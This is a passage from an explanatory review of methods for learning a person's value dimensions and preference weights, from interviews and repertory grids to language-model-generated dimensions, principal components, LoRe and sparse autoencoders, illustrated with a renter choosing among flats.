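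In the other simulation, drivers cross a road network adapted from a map of Shanghai. They care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency, which the researchers defined as low fuel consumption, low speed and short travel time. Here the procedure got some weights badly wrong.

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights of one driver | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

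Both sets of weights lead to the same routes, and they give the same ranking for 95 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of journeys. Fuel consumption and travel time rise and fall together on these roads, so the driver's behaviour fits either set of weights. An adviser who reported the learned weights would tell this driver that she cares about the environment, when she doesn't care about it at all.

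In both simulations, the researchers also decided in advance which dimensions matter. They built agents whose preferences depend only on the listed values, so the experiments could not have shown that a value was missing from the list. They also gave the procedure the exact frequencies of the agents' actions, which an observer of a real person would have to estimate from a sample. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results carry over to real data.

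*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) fits weights to groups of similar agents instead of to each agent. One test uses a simulated car with the values of achievement, safety and comfort. Achievement here means reaching the destination, whereas in Schwartz's list it means personal success by the standards of one's society.

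The 28 agents in this test had 14 different sets of weights, and the algorithm sorted them into between four and six groups. The group weights reproduced 91 per cent of the agents' overall preferences in comparisons the researchers had held back. But the learned comfort reward agreed with the agents' own judgements of comfort only 75 per cent of the time. Accurate predictions of overall preferences therefore don't show that each named dimension measures what it should. The method also needs many answers. Each agent supplied 100 overall comparisons and 100 on each of the three values before the algorithm began asking for more, and the researchers leave reducing these further queries to future work.

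Holgado-Sánchez and three colleagues had already tested an earlier version on real choices in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025). The data came from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that the values guiding these choices were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. If it was better on only one of these, as in 28 per cent of cases, they used the model to determine which route was more comfortable.

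When the researchers fitted a single set of weights to all the travellers, comfort received 0.99 and the other two values received no weight. These weights reproduced 80.7 per cent of the choices. The comfort score probably measured whatever predicted the choices, so the weights don't show that train travellers in Switzerland are indifferent to ticket prices. The model used the time and cost of each route as inputs when it learned to score comfort, and the researchers suspect that it exploited the cases they had left open.

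Sorting the travellers into three groups gave a more believable result and reproduced 84.5 per cent of the choices. About 262 travellers put nearly all their weight on comfort, 88 put most of it on time, and 38 put most of it on cost. The algorithm had no information about why people were travelling, yet business trips made up 23 per cent of the time group and only 9 per cent of the whole sample. This is some evidence that the groups reflect real differences between people. But the researchers still chose the three values and defined comfort themselves.

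### Asking the person

In *The Psychology of Personal Constructs* (1955), the psychologist George Kelly described a way to find out which distinctions a person draws without suggesting any to her. The interviewer names three familiar items and asks how two are alike but different from the third. Kelly's clients compared people in their lives, such as a parent, a friend and a boss. Mira could compare flat 1, flat 2 and her present room.

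Suppose she answers that in flat 1 and her room she can sleep with the window open, while in flat 2 she would have to keep it shut. Her answer gives a dimension in her own words, with a description of each end, that a score out of 10 for quiet doesn't quite capture. The interviewer then repeats the question with another three items until she has nothing new to add. Finally, she rates every flat on every dimension, and the resulting table is her repertory grid.

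Mira may not care about every distinction she draws. She might, for example, group two flats because both have green front doors. Interviewers can check this with a later technique called laddering, in which they ask which end of a dimension she prefers and why. Interviewers also influence the result by choosing the items. If the heating works in every flat on the adviser's list, Mira will probably never mention heating.

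In Keeney's interviews, described in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the adviser starts from the decision. She asks what the person would want if nothing limited him, what would make an option terrible, and what other people affected by the decision would worry about. After each answer, she asks why it matters. If Mira wants a short commute because it leaves her evenings free, the commute is a means to free evenings, and an additive model that included both would count the same benefit twice. If Mira can say only that free evenings matter to her, they are what Keeney calls a fundamental objective.

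People asked to list their objectives often leave many out. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked participants to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, then to mark every objective that was relevant to them on a longer list the researchers had compiled. Across three studies, participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they later marked, and they considered the missing ones almost as important as the ones they had listed. The researchers found the same pattern in a case study at a high-tech firm.

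People may have picked up some of these objectives from the list itself, since it is easy to tick a plausible item. The high importance ratings make it unlikely that they picked up all of them this way. Two of Mira's three dimensions, rent and commute, are what most people would mention first, and her adviser should expect her list to be incomplete.

*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), by the same three researchers, compared ways of helping people list more objectives. The two that worked best were giving people the names of categories of objectives, and challenging them to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing. Both increased the number of objectives without lowering their quality. So the adviser could tell Mira that she has probably forgotten something and offer headings such as "the building" and "the neighbourhood" before suggesting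 anything specific.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a language model interview people. It asked how a chatbot should respond in a difficult situation, such as when someone wants advice about an abortion, and tried to find out what the interviewee would pay attention to in choosing a response. It then summarised the answers on a values card, with a title and a short list of things to attend to. Mira's card might be titled "Room to recover" and list evenings with nothing planned and nights when no noise wakes her. An adviser would learn much more about what she means from this card than from the word "comfort".

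The researchers tried the method with 500 Americans and three divisive questions. They merged cards that expressed the same value, and participants judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in a given situation would become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a network called a moral graph, which covers many people's values rather than one person's. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well.

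That result shows that people accept the cards, but it doesn't show that the cards predict their choices. The cards also contain no weights, so an adviser could not use Mira's card to work out how much rent she would pay for an undisturbed night.

### Reasons written by a language model

Interviews take time, and most records of people's choices don't include them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to generate possible reasons for the choices.

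Learning a person's preferences from embeddings is difficult when the person has made only a few choices. If the encoder, the model that produces the embeddings, represents each option by 4,096 numbers, twenty choices can't determine 4,096 weights. Suppose a student chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that she prefers small classes, but a standard Bradley–Terry model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason, including that Brown comes first in the alphabet.

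Language models can usually identify sensible reasons when they explain a choice in words. The method uses this ability to find a small number of named directions in the 4,096-dimensional embedding space. Its five stages would be as follows if applied to flats.

1. **Sampling pairs.** The method draws pairs of flats from a large collection. Some pairs have similar embeddings and others very different ones, so that the reasons will cover both small and large differences.
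2. **Collecting reasons.** For each pair, a language model writes a fixed number of reasons to choose one flat and the same number to choose the other.
3. **Condensing them into dimensions.** The model groups similar reasons into themes and turns the most important themes into dimensions. Each has a name, a description of its low and high ends, and a sketch of the kind of person who would prefer each end.
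4. **Scoring the options.** For each dimension, the model judges many pairs of flats and says which one scores higher, or that the difference is negligible. A Bradley–Terry model converts these verdicts into a score for every flat. The verdicts are about which flat is quieter, for example, and not about which is better.
5. **Finding the directions.** Ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum while keeping the weights small, predicts the scores from the embeddings. The fitted weights define a direction in embedding space, and moving along it should make a flat quieter.

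No one has asked Mira anything yet. When she chooses between two flats, the method measures the difference between them along each direction. Suppose flat 1 is 1.5 units higher on "quiet" and 1 unit lower on "short commute", and her weights on these directions are 0.8 and 0.4. The difference in utility is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so the model predicts a 69 per cent probability that she will pick flat 1. The method has to estimate only ten weights from her choices.

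She can also correct the model. After each choice, it shows her statements about the three dimensions on which the options differ most, such as "You like quiet". In one version of the interface, she can confirm or remove each statement. In the other, she can change the level, with five options for films that range from "prefer to skip" to "love". The method averages her responses into a provisional set of weights, θ̄, and chooses the final weights θ to minimise

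−Σ log P(choice | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The sum is small when the weights make her actual choices likely. The second term penalises large weights, and the third penalises weights that are far from those implied by her corrections. The constants λ and μ set the strength of these penalties.

#### The two experiments

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses in advance. In one, 450 people read moral dilemmas and chose the action that was "more ethical or understandable". In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch right now. Each person made 20 choices, and both experiments used ten dimensions.

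The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups: one only made choices, one could confirm or remove statements, and one could change the levels. They measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the others. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Condition | Comparison model | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
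| Confirm or remove | Same named dimensions, without corrections | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change the level | Same named dimensions, without corrections | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The gains in the top row are large and consistent, but ten random directions are a weak baseline. On average, they preserve only 10/4,096, or about 0.24 per cent, of the variation between options, while the named dimensions preserve about 15 per cent. Principal components, the unnamed directions along which the options vary most, are a stronger baseline. The named dimensions did better than these on the dilemmas and about equally well on the films. So naming the dimensions didn't reduce accuracy, but only the dilemma results suggest that it improved it.

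Corrections helped in three of the four cases. In the fourth, films in the confirm-or-remove condition, they led to a slight loss that was not statistically significant. Corrections helped most after only a few choices and less as the number of choices grew, as expected if they mainly supply information that the choices have not yet provided.

The accuracy figures depend on how λ and μ were tuned. The software used fixed values during the experiments, which turned out to give the corrections too much influence. The researchers later chose better values using some participants and measured accuracy on others. This is a fair test of the method, but anyone applying it to flats would need a pilot study to find suitable values.

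#### Summaries that people preferred

Participants who could make corrections also compared two summaries of their preferences, one from a model that used their corrections and one from a model that did not. In both experiments, they preferred the summary from the model that used them. The preference was about twice as strong for films, including in the confirm-or-remove condition, where it averaged 1.07 on a signed six-point scale. The corrections had not improved the predictions in that condition, yet participants also rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate.

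Participants may have liked these summaries because they had just approved many of the statements in them. They judged summaries from the original settings, while the accuracy figures come from the tuned ones, so the two results aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, if Mira says that a summary describes her well, her adviser should check it against choices that the model has not seen. The same caution applies to the finding that 89 per cent of people felt well represented by the process behind the values cards.

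#### Whose dimensions these are

The language model writes ten dimensions before any participant arrives, and everyone in an experiment gets the same ten. Participants can change how much they care about a dimension, but the interface doesn't let them add new ones. The method therefore learns how much weight each person gives to dimensions the model chose.

The researchers started with a larger pool for the experiments and kept the ten dimensions on which the options varied most, but options can vary widely in ways that nobody cares about. The list for moral dilemmas includes efficiency, decisiveness, creativity and financial prudence, but none of its ten names refers to harm, fairness or kindness. The model would still give ten weights to someone who judged every dilemma by who would get hurt, but those weights would be on dimensions such as privacy or tradition.

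The descriptions can also be loaded. The dilemma list has a dimension called moral integrity, and the language model's description of the typical person at its low end is "someone who prioritizes outcomes over ethical consistency". But a person who breaks a promise to protect a friend might consider that an act of integrity. The model can infer her values incorrectly if she rejects the label, and accepting it means adopting the model's definition of integrity.

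The method also works less well in some domains than in others. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied it to wines and to language models' answers, but did not test either application on people. Its 15 dimensions for language models' answers, which include conciseness, clarity and efficiency, captured only 6 per cent of the variation and overlapped considerably. They acknowledge that the method's dimensions may inherit biases from the language model it uses, and that they did not check the dimensions against an independent list. The method also needs a set of options from a single domain, and they did not study whether dimensions from one domain work in another.

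An adviser could avoid some of these problems by using the model's list as Bond, Carlson and Keeney used theirs. Mira would first name her own dimensions, and the adviser would warn her that she has probably missed some. She would then see the model's suggestions, mark the ones that matter to her and reword any that don't fit. The adviser could score the flats on the resulting list with the last two stages of the method, which work for any dimension that the language model can judge from a description. The experiments gave everyone a fixed list, so it is unknown whether this would predict her choices better than the model's own ten dimensions.

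## Discovering dimensions in recorded choices

A list of dimensions written by a language model may miss some. Some researchers therefore look for dimensions in a large record of choices, without naming any in advance. They developed their methods for comparisons between chatbots' answers, because public datasets contain hundreds of thousands of them, but the same mathematics would apply to choices between flats.

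The starting point is an embedding e for each option. The simplest utility function multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, which we write as wᵀe. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a choice depends only on the difference in utility, which is wᵀΔ, where

Δ = e(chosen) − e(rejected)

Each recorded choice becomes an arrow from the rejected option to the chosen one, so whatever the two options have in common cancels out. w is a direction in the same space, and the model predicts a choice correctly when the arrow points less than 90 degrees away from w.

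Mira's choices alone would give the adviser only this one direction. It might rank flats exactly as she does, but it combines quiet, rent and commute without showing how to separate them. Splitting it into dimensions requires more information, which can come from differences between the options or between people.

### Principal components of the differences

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) find dimensions of preference by applying principal component analysis to the differences between options. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models.

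1. They take 550,000 pairs of answers with a label for the better one. People supplied some of the labels and a GPT model supplied others.
2. A language model or reward model turns each answer into an embedding of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, and they subtract the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen one's.
3. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.
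4. Each component serves as a small reward model, which scores an answer by how far its embedding lies along that direction.
5. For a new user, they take a few comparisons and measure each component's prediction error Lᵢ on them. Each component gets a weight proportional to exp(−Lᵢ), and the user's reward is the weighted sum.

The method computes the components from the matrix Σ, the average of ΔΔᵀ over all pairs. If a person had made the opposite choice, Δ would become −Δ but ΔΔᵀ would stay the same, so the components do not depend on what anyone chose. They describe how the answers differ, and the method uses preferences only in the last step. The sign of a component is arbitrary for the same reason, so Luo and colleagues say that one must consider both a direction and its opposite.

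They also give a mathematical argument for expecting the components to resemble preferences. Using an approximation to the logistic curve, they find that the best preference direction w satisfies Σw = (2λ/c)w, where λ is a positive penalty on large weights and c is a constant from the approximation. This has the form of the equation for a principal component, though they describe the connection as approximate. However, the equation has no nonzero solution. The approximation is 1 − σ(x) ≈ 1/2 − x/4, so c is −1/4, and the equation requires a direction along which the data have negative variance, which is impossible. The problem arises because they assume that the differences average zero, which removes the simplest evidence of what people prefer, the average of chosen minus rejected.

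The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments. Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 components on comparisons sorted by criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour. With a small model, Gemma 2B, one component matched the humour labels 96.4 per cent of the time, against 69.0 per cent for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Choosing the best of 100 components on the test questions inflates the score, but luck does not explain the humour result. Even with 80 comparisons, the minimum for any criterion, the best of 100 components would typically score about 64 per cent if all were right only by chance. The same component was joint best for user-friendliness, so "humour" would be a misleading name for it. The researchers did not examine the components one by one to find out what they measure.

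They then adapted the method to each criterion using five examples.

| Average accuracy (per cent) | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One trained reward model, no adaptation | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| 100 random directions, uniform | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| 100 random directions, Gaussian | 77.1 | 87.5 |
| 100 principal components | 90.0 | 93.1 |

Principal components did best with both models, but with Gemma, random directions gave 13.4 of the 18.6 points of improvement, so most of the gain came from adapting to the criterion, not from the choice of directions. The "users" in this test were criteria from a benchmark. Five examples were enough to find a direction for humour, but a person like Mira weighs several things at once, and the experiment does not show that five of her choices would reveal them.

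### A shared basis with weights for each person

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use the differences between people. They give person u the reward function

r = eᵀVwᵤ

The K columns of the matrix V are directions in embedding space, and they are the same for everyone. The K numbers in wᵤ are person u's weights on those directions. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers and K = 8, V has 32,768 entries, but each new person adds only eight numbers. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict someone's taste in films from a few of their own ratings and the ratings of other people.

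LoRe fits V and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Each person's weights must be at least zero and add up to 1. For a new user, it keeps V fixed and fits only the weights. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies a similar factorisation to the parameters inside the reward model. Each user's adjustment is a shared matrix multiplied by an individual one.

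Bose and colleagues reported large gains over a single reward model for everyone.

| Dataset | Single model (per cent) | LoRe (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, 2,000 simulated users with very diverse preferences | 86.4 | 93.8 |
| Reddit summaries, 40 paid workers, 100 examples per training user | 60.0 | 65.6 |
| PRISM, 1,286 real users | 62.5 | 71.0 |

The simulated users are a favourable test because the researchers built each one as a weighted combination of ten reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. PRISM is much harder. It contains conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries, and LoRe had fewer than four training examples per person on average. A later replication casts doubt on the 8.5-point gain, which would be impressive from so few choices.

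### Sparse autoencoders

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for dimensions that a person can understand. Their three-step procedure uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with a few active features and then reconstructs the input from them.

1. They train the autoencoder on the difference between the embeddings of answer A and answer B, without telling it which answer won. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that answer B does.
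2. A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model uses the description to judge 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values.
3. They use logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affects the choice when the difference in length is held constant.

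The first two steps give what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways the answers in a dataset differ. The third step gives expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer people chose. If every flat in Mira's record has a balcony, we cannot tell from the record whether she cares about balconies, however many choices it contains.

This distinction reveals a large difference between two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose participants were all asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, researchers asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or offer practical suggestions. An analyst who used only PRISM could easily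 conclude that people disagree mainly about tone.

The 32 features keep much of the information in the choices. Movva and colleagues measure this by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly drawn case where A won higher than one where B won, so 0.5 is chance. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. In 5,000 comparisons from Community Alignment where people explained their choices in writing, a language model judged that at least one active feature matched the explanation 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features.

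An expressed preference is not necessarily a value. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability reduced an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found people asking what to wear to a formal event or how to build a website, which answers about the environment did not address. The annotators' preference about sustainability probably depends on the topic and so fails the test of preferential independence. An adviser should therefore not give sustainability the same weight when Mira asks about heating.

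### Why the axes are not identifiable

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would fix it uniquely. In LoRe's formula without its constraint on the weights, the columns of V are not identifiable. For any invertible matrix R with K rows and columns, we can replace V by VR and w by R⁻¹w. Since

(VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw

every utility stays the same, and so does every predicted choice.

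Suppose the two columns of V stand for quiet and short commute. Mira still has weights of 0.8 and 0.4 on them, and her neighbour has weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Let R have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The new columns are the sum of the old ones, "quiet and close", and their difference, "quiet but far". Each person's new weights are half the sum and half the difference of their old weights.

| | Quiet | Short commute | Utility difference |
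|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 1 minus flat 2 | 1.5 | −1 | |
| Mira's weights | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Neighbour's weights | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

| | Quiet and close | Quiet but far | Utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 1 minus flat 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | |
| Mira's weights | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Neighbour's weights | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

For Mira, the new calculation is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.8, as before. The two descriptions give the same result for every person and every pair of flats, so recording more choices can't help us decide between them. But someone reading the second table might tell Mira that she likes living far from work. Stretching an axis can be misleading too. If we double all the quiet scores and halve their weights, Mira's weights become 0.4 and 0.4, and she appears to care equally about quiet and commute.

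This problem is milder than the one Armstrong and Mindermann found, where behaviour did not determine the reward function. Here the Bradley–Terry model supplies an assumption about how people choose. Under that assumption, enough varied choices determine each person's direction Vw, and only its division into axes remains arbitrary. The choice of axes matters a great deal to an adviser who wants to tell Mira what she values or let her correct a single weight, but not to one who only wants to predict her choices.

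### What extra assumptions can settle

Requiring the axes to be at right angles does not determine them, because "quiet and close" and "quiet but far" are at right angles, just as quiet and short commute are. Principal component analysis also ranks the axes by variance, which determines them except for their signs, provided no two variances are equal. But the axes it finds depend on which flats are available. Suppose the quiet flats in Mira's city tend to be far from her work, so that differences in quiet and in short commute each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.6. The variance is then 1.6 along "quiet but far" and 0.4 along "quiet and close", and these are the two principal components. In a city where quiet and commute were uncorrelated and quiet varied more, the components would be quiet and commute, even if Mira's preferences were the same.

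People usually choose perpendicular axes because they don't duplicate each other. This makes calculation easier, but people's concerns needn't be organised that way. In Luo and colleagues' results, the component weights for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humour and with those for linguistic creativity.

LoRe's rule that weights can't be negative excludes the second description above, because the neighbour's weight on "quiet but far" is −0.3. The rule makes sense when a column stands for something everybody wants more of, such as quiet. It is less suitable for matters of taste, such as whether an answer uses lists or paragraphs, because LoRe then needs two opposite columns to represent opposite tastes. Even with the rule, the axes remain partly arbitrary. If Mira's weights on two columns are 0.6 and 0.4, we can move the first column 20 per cent further from the second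 and change her weights to 0.5 and 0.5 without changing her utilities.

Sparsity favours axes on which most pairs of options differ in only a few respects. Suppose many pairs of flats differ in quiet but have the same commute. A difference of 1.5 units of quiet is described by one number on the original axes but needs two on the new ones, 0.75 of "quiet and close" and 0.75 of "quiet but far", so sparsity favours the original axes. If quiet and distance always rose together, it would favour "quiet but far" instead, so the axes chosen under this assumption also depend on which options are compared.

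The argument for sparsity is that people usually describe the difference between two things with a few concepts. I find this more convincing than the argument for right angles, partly because Movva and colleagues checked their features against people's own explanations, which the autoencoder had never seen. That check supplies information the choices lack. Wojtowicz and colleagues go further and use language to pick the axes.

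### Testing for individual directions

LoRe gives each person one set of weights, which mixes what everyone wants with what is peculiar to that person. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two by writing

wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ

The weights w̄ are the same for everyone, and δᵤ is person u's deviation from them. Vw̄ is the population's shared direction, and V(w̄ + δᵤ) is person u's direction. The weights can be negative, and the method penalises large values of Vw̄ and Vδᵤ. Replacing V by VR would change the columns of V but not the combined directions, so Eldagla and colleagues report only the combined directions. To get separate axes, they suggest applying principal component analysis to the deviations Vδᵤ and then varimax, a rotation that makes the axes easier to interpret.

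To measure what the individual terms contribute, they set every δᵤ to zero after fitting and see how much accuracy on new comparisons falls. In a second test, they predict each person's choices with a direction fitted to somebody else. If the individual directions contain real information about people, the swap should make the predictions worse.

#### Planted preferences

The researchers first checked that the method could find individual preferences where they existed. They created 60 artificial users, each with likes and dislikes among ten concepts, who all judged answers from the same pool of 1,200. Users disagreed about which answer was better in 37 per cent of the distinct pairs. In one run, a single direction for everyone predicted 52 per cent of new choices correctly, while each user's own direction predicted 91 per cent. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage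 points more accurate than another user's.

This experiment also showed the effect of LoRe's sign constraint, which forces it to give every user the same preferences when it has only one column. LoRe scored 51 per cent with one column, while Reward Basis Decomposition scored 89 per cent because it could give users opposite weights. LoRe needed two columns to match that score. Neither method distinguished users well, though. Reward Basis Decomposition assigned about half of them a direction closer to another user's true preferences than to their own.

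#### Real preferences

The method showed no such benefit in real data from 200 English-speaking users of Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. The fitted model predicted new choices about 3 percentage points better than the original reward model, but the whole gain came from the shared direction. The individual terms changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero.

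The researchers tried nine settings for the penalty, including no penalty, in case too strong a penalty was suppressing the individual terms, but none helped. Restricting the analysis to the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons didn't help either. The researchers held out individual turns of conversations, so the training data could include other turns from the same conversation. If anything, this should have made individual preferences easier to find.

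They also tried to learn the preferences of 60 new users from a few comparisons, with V and w̄ held fixed.

| Comparisons per new user | Shared direction (per cent) | With individual term (per cent) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Personalising never helped on average. For a new user like Mira, the adviser would have done slightly better by assuming she wanted what everyone else wanted.

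On PRISM, which has 1,029 users, a person's own direction also had approximately zero advantage over another person's. PRISM has much less data per person, so the researchers checked whether it was enough to detect individual preferences. Using the real embeddings, they replaced any existing preference along a chosen direction with a new one, making half the users prefer one end and half the other. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The method can therefore find a strong individual preference in this amount of data.

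However, the planted preference was very strong. Its size was half the median length of the difference between two answers' embeddings. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the part of a difference that lies along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of its length, so the planted signal was about 32 times larger than that. The researchers also tested a stronger signal, but no weaker one except zero. They acknowledge that they could have missed weaker preferences, or preferences that the embeddings represent differently.

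#### Interpreting the shared direction

Even the shared direction is hard to interpret. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users in half and fitted a direction to each half, the two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet their scores for new pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and they predicted choices almost equally well. Answers vary little along many directions in embedding space, so two different vectors can rank them in nearly the same way.

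Naming the direction introduces another source of error. The researchers represented concepts such as confidence and fluency by having a language model write contrasting pairs of answers and averaging the differences between their embeddings. When they gave the same instructions to another model, the direction for each concept changed. The cosine between the two versions averaged 0.67 for six concepts, and for repetition it was −0.25 (an angle of about 104 degrees). The shared direction's cosines with the concepts were all below 0.08. On this evidence, the label "confidence" would reflect the model that wrote the examples as much as the people who made the choices.

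### The correction to LoRe

Eldagla and colleagues ran the code released by LoRe's developers as a comparison and found an error in how it prepared the data. The code stored the chosen answer as ordinary text but the rejected answer as a list, so rejected answers reached the reward model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the chosen answer by its lack of extra punctuation. The held-out data had the same flaw, so testing on new comparisons did not expose it.

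With both answers formatted in the same way, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the original reward model. A second correction made the code use the reward model's final scoring direction instead of part of an internal layer, which it had used by mistake. On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe predicted 99.5 per cent of its training choices but only 61 per cent of new ones, which suggests that it had memorised the training data.

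The 0.98 comes from the rerun, whereas Bose and colleagues reported an accuracy of 71.0 per cent on PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues say LoRe's developers told them privately that the error had affected the published numbers. But they don't explain how the same error led to both 0.98 and 71.0 per cent, and they did not rerun the tests on Reddit summaries or PersonalLLM. Until someone does, the published gains on real users are weak evidence that a few choices reveal a person's weights. The correction does not affect the formula r = eᵀVw, which Reward Basis Decomposition also uses.

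### One preference that does vary between people

Movva and colleagues reached a more encouraging result on Community Alignment in their preprint of October 2025. They estimated how much the effect of each feature varied from one annotator to another. The effect varied most for whether an answer used paragraphs or a bulleted list. This feature's average weight was −0.37, meaning that most people preferred lists, but the standard deviation between annotators was 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. They estimated that 18 per cent of annotators preferred paragraphs.

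They then personalised the weight on this feature alone. They fitted a general model to annotators with fewer than 100 annotations. For each remaining annotator, they started from the general model's weight and adjusted it using 1 to 16 of that annotator's conversations, moving it only as far as the data justified. With 16 conversations, AUC on the annotator's other conversations rose by up to 1.1 per cent, a small but statistically significant gain.

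| | Eldagla and colleagues | Movva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 users with at least 50 comparisons | Annotators with at least 100 annotations |
| Description of answers | 4,096 numbers from a reward model | 32 features from a sparse autoencoder |
| Fitted for each person | 1 to 20 weights on learned directions | One weight on one selected feature |
| General model fitted to | The same users, or 140 others for new users | Annotators with fewer than 100 annotations |
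| Measure | Accuracy | AUC |
| Effect of personalising | −0.07 ± 0.19 points | Up to +1.1 per cent |

The number of weights is one likely reason for the difference. Estimating several weights from a few choices adds noise, which is consistent with the losses at 5 and 10 comparisons in Eldagla and colleagues' test. Movva and colleagues estimated only one weight, for a dimension on which they had already found that people disagreed. The basis V may also have left out the distinction between paragraphs and lists, since most of what improves V's predictions is common to everyone. If it did, a deviation δᵤ could not add the distinction back, because δᵤ can only move a person's direction within the space that V covers.

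The measures also differ, because accuracy changes only when a prediction switches from one answer to the other, whereas AUC can improve when only the model's confidence changes. And one feature can't improve the average by much, even if it matters a lot to a few people. If it is active in one pair out of eight (the average when 4 of 32 features are active) and 18 per cent of people have the minority taste, correcting their weights would affect only about 2 per cent of all comparisons.

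The 1.1 per cent may also not be entirely due to differences between individuals. The general model came from people who had done few annotations, while the test used people who had done many. If the frequent annotators as a group liked lists more or less than the others did, adjusting each one's weight would improve the predictions even if they all agreed with one another. Movva and colleagues compared each personalised model with the general one but, unlike Eldagla and colleagues, did not swap weights between annotators. They also seem to have selected the feature using some of the annotators they later tested. This probably made little difference, because the feature's lead was large and their estimates were similar in two separate halves of the annotators.

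The two results are compatible if people in this dataset differ somewhat in their taste for formatting and the more general method is too noisy to detect it. Two experiments could check this. The first would use the paragraph-or-list direction as the only column for individual deviations in Eldagla and colleagues' model. The second would swap weights between Movva and colleagues' annotators. If the gain remained after the swap, it would not come from differences between individuals.

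An adviser with only Mira's choices and a large dataset of other people's should therefore start with the shared direction, then personalise a few dimensions on which people are known to disagree. She would need to confirm what those dimensions mean, and the flats she compares would have to differ on them.

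## Measuring how much each dimension matters

A few choices rarely reveal how Mira's preferences differ from other people's, so decision analysts ask her directly. They use some questions to build a scale within one dimension, such as how much better a 20-minute commute is than a 40-minute one. They use others to set the weights, which determine how much commuting counts relative to rent and quiet. The mathematics of both is well understood, but the answers are less dependable because people respond differently when the wording, the starting point or the form of reply changes.

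### A scale within one dimension

Suppose the flats Mira could take cost 800 to 1,300 euros, are 10 to 60 minutes from her work and score 0 to 10 for quiet. On each dimension, the worst level gets a value of 0 and the best gets 1. If value changes linearly between the two, a 35-minute commute gets 0.5.

Midpoint questions test whether the line is straight. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) describes the usual procedure. For Mira's commute, it would go as follows.

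1. The adviser suggests a level, say 35 minutes, and asks which improvement she would pay more rent for, the one from 60 to 35 minutes or the one from 35 to 10.
2. If she would pay more for one of them, the adviser moves the level until she would pay the same for both. Mira settles on 40 minutes, which therefore gets a value of 0.5.
3. The same question about the range from 60 to 40 minutes finds the level worth 0.25, and the range from 40 to 10 gives the level worth 0.75.
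4. As a check, the adviser asks whether the step from 0.25 to 0.5 is worth as much to her as the step from 0.5 to 0.75. If it isn't, she revises the midpoint.

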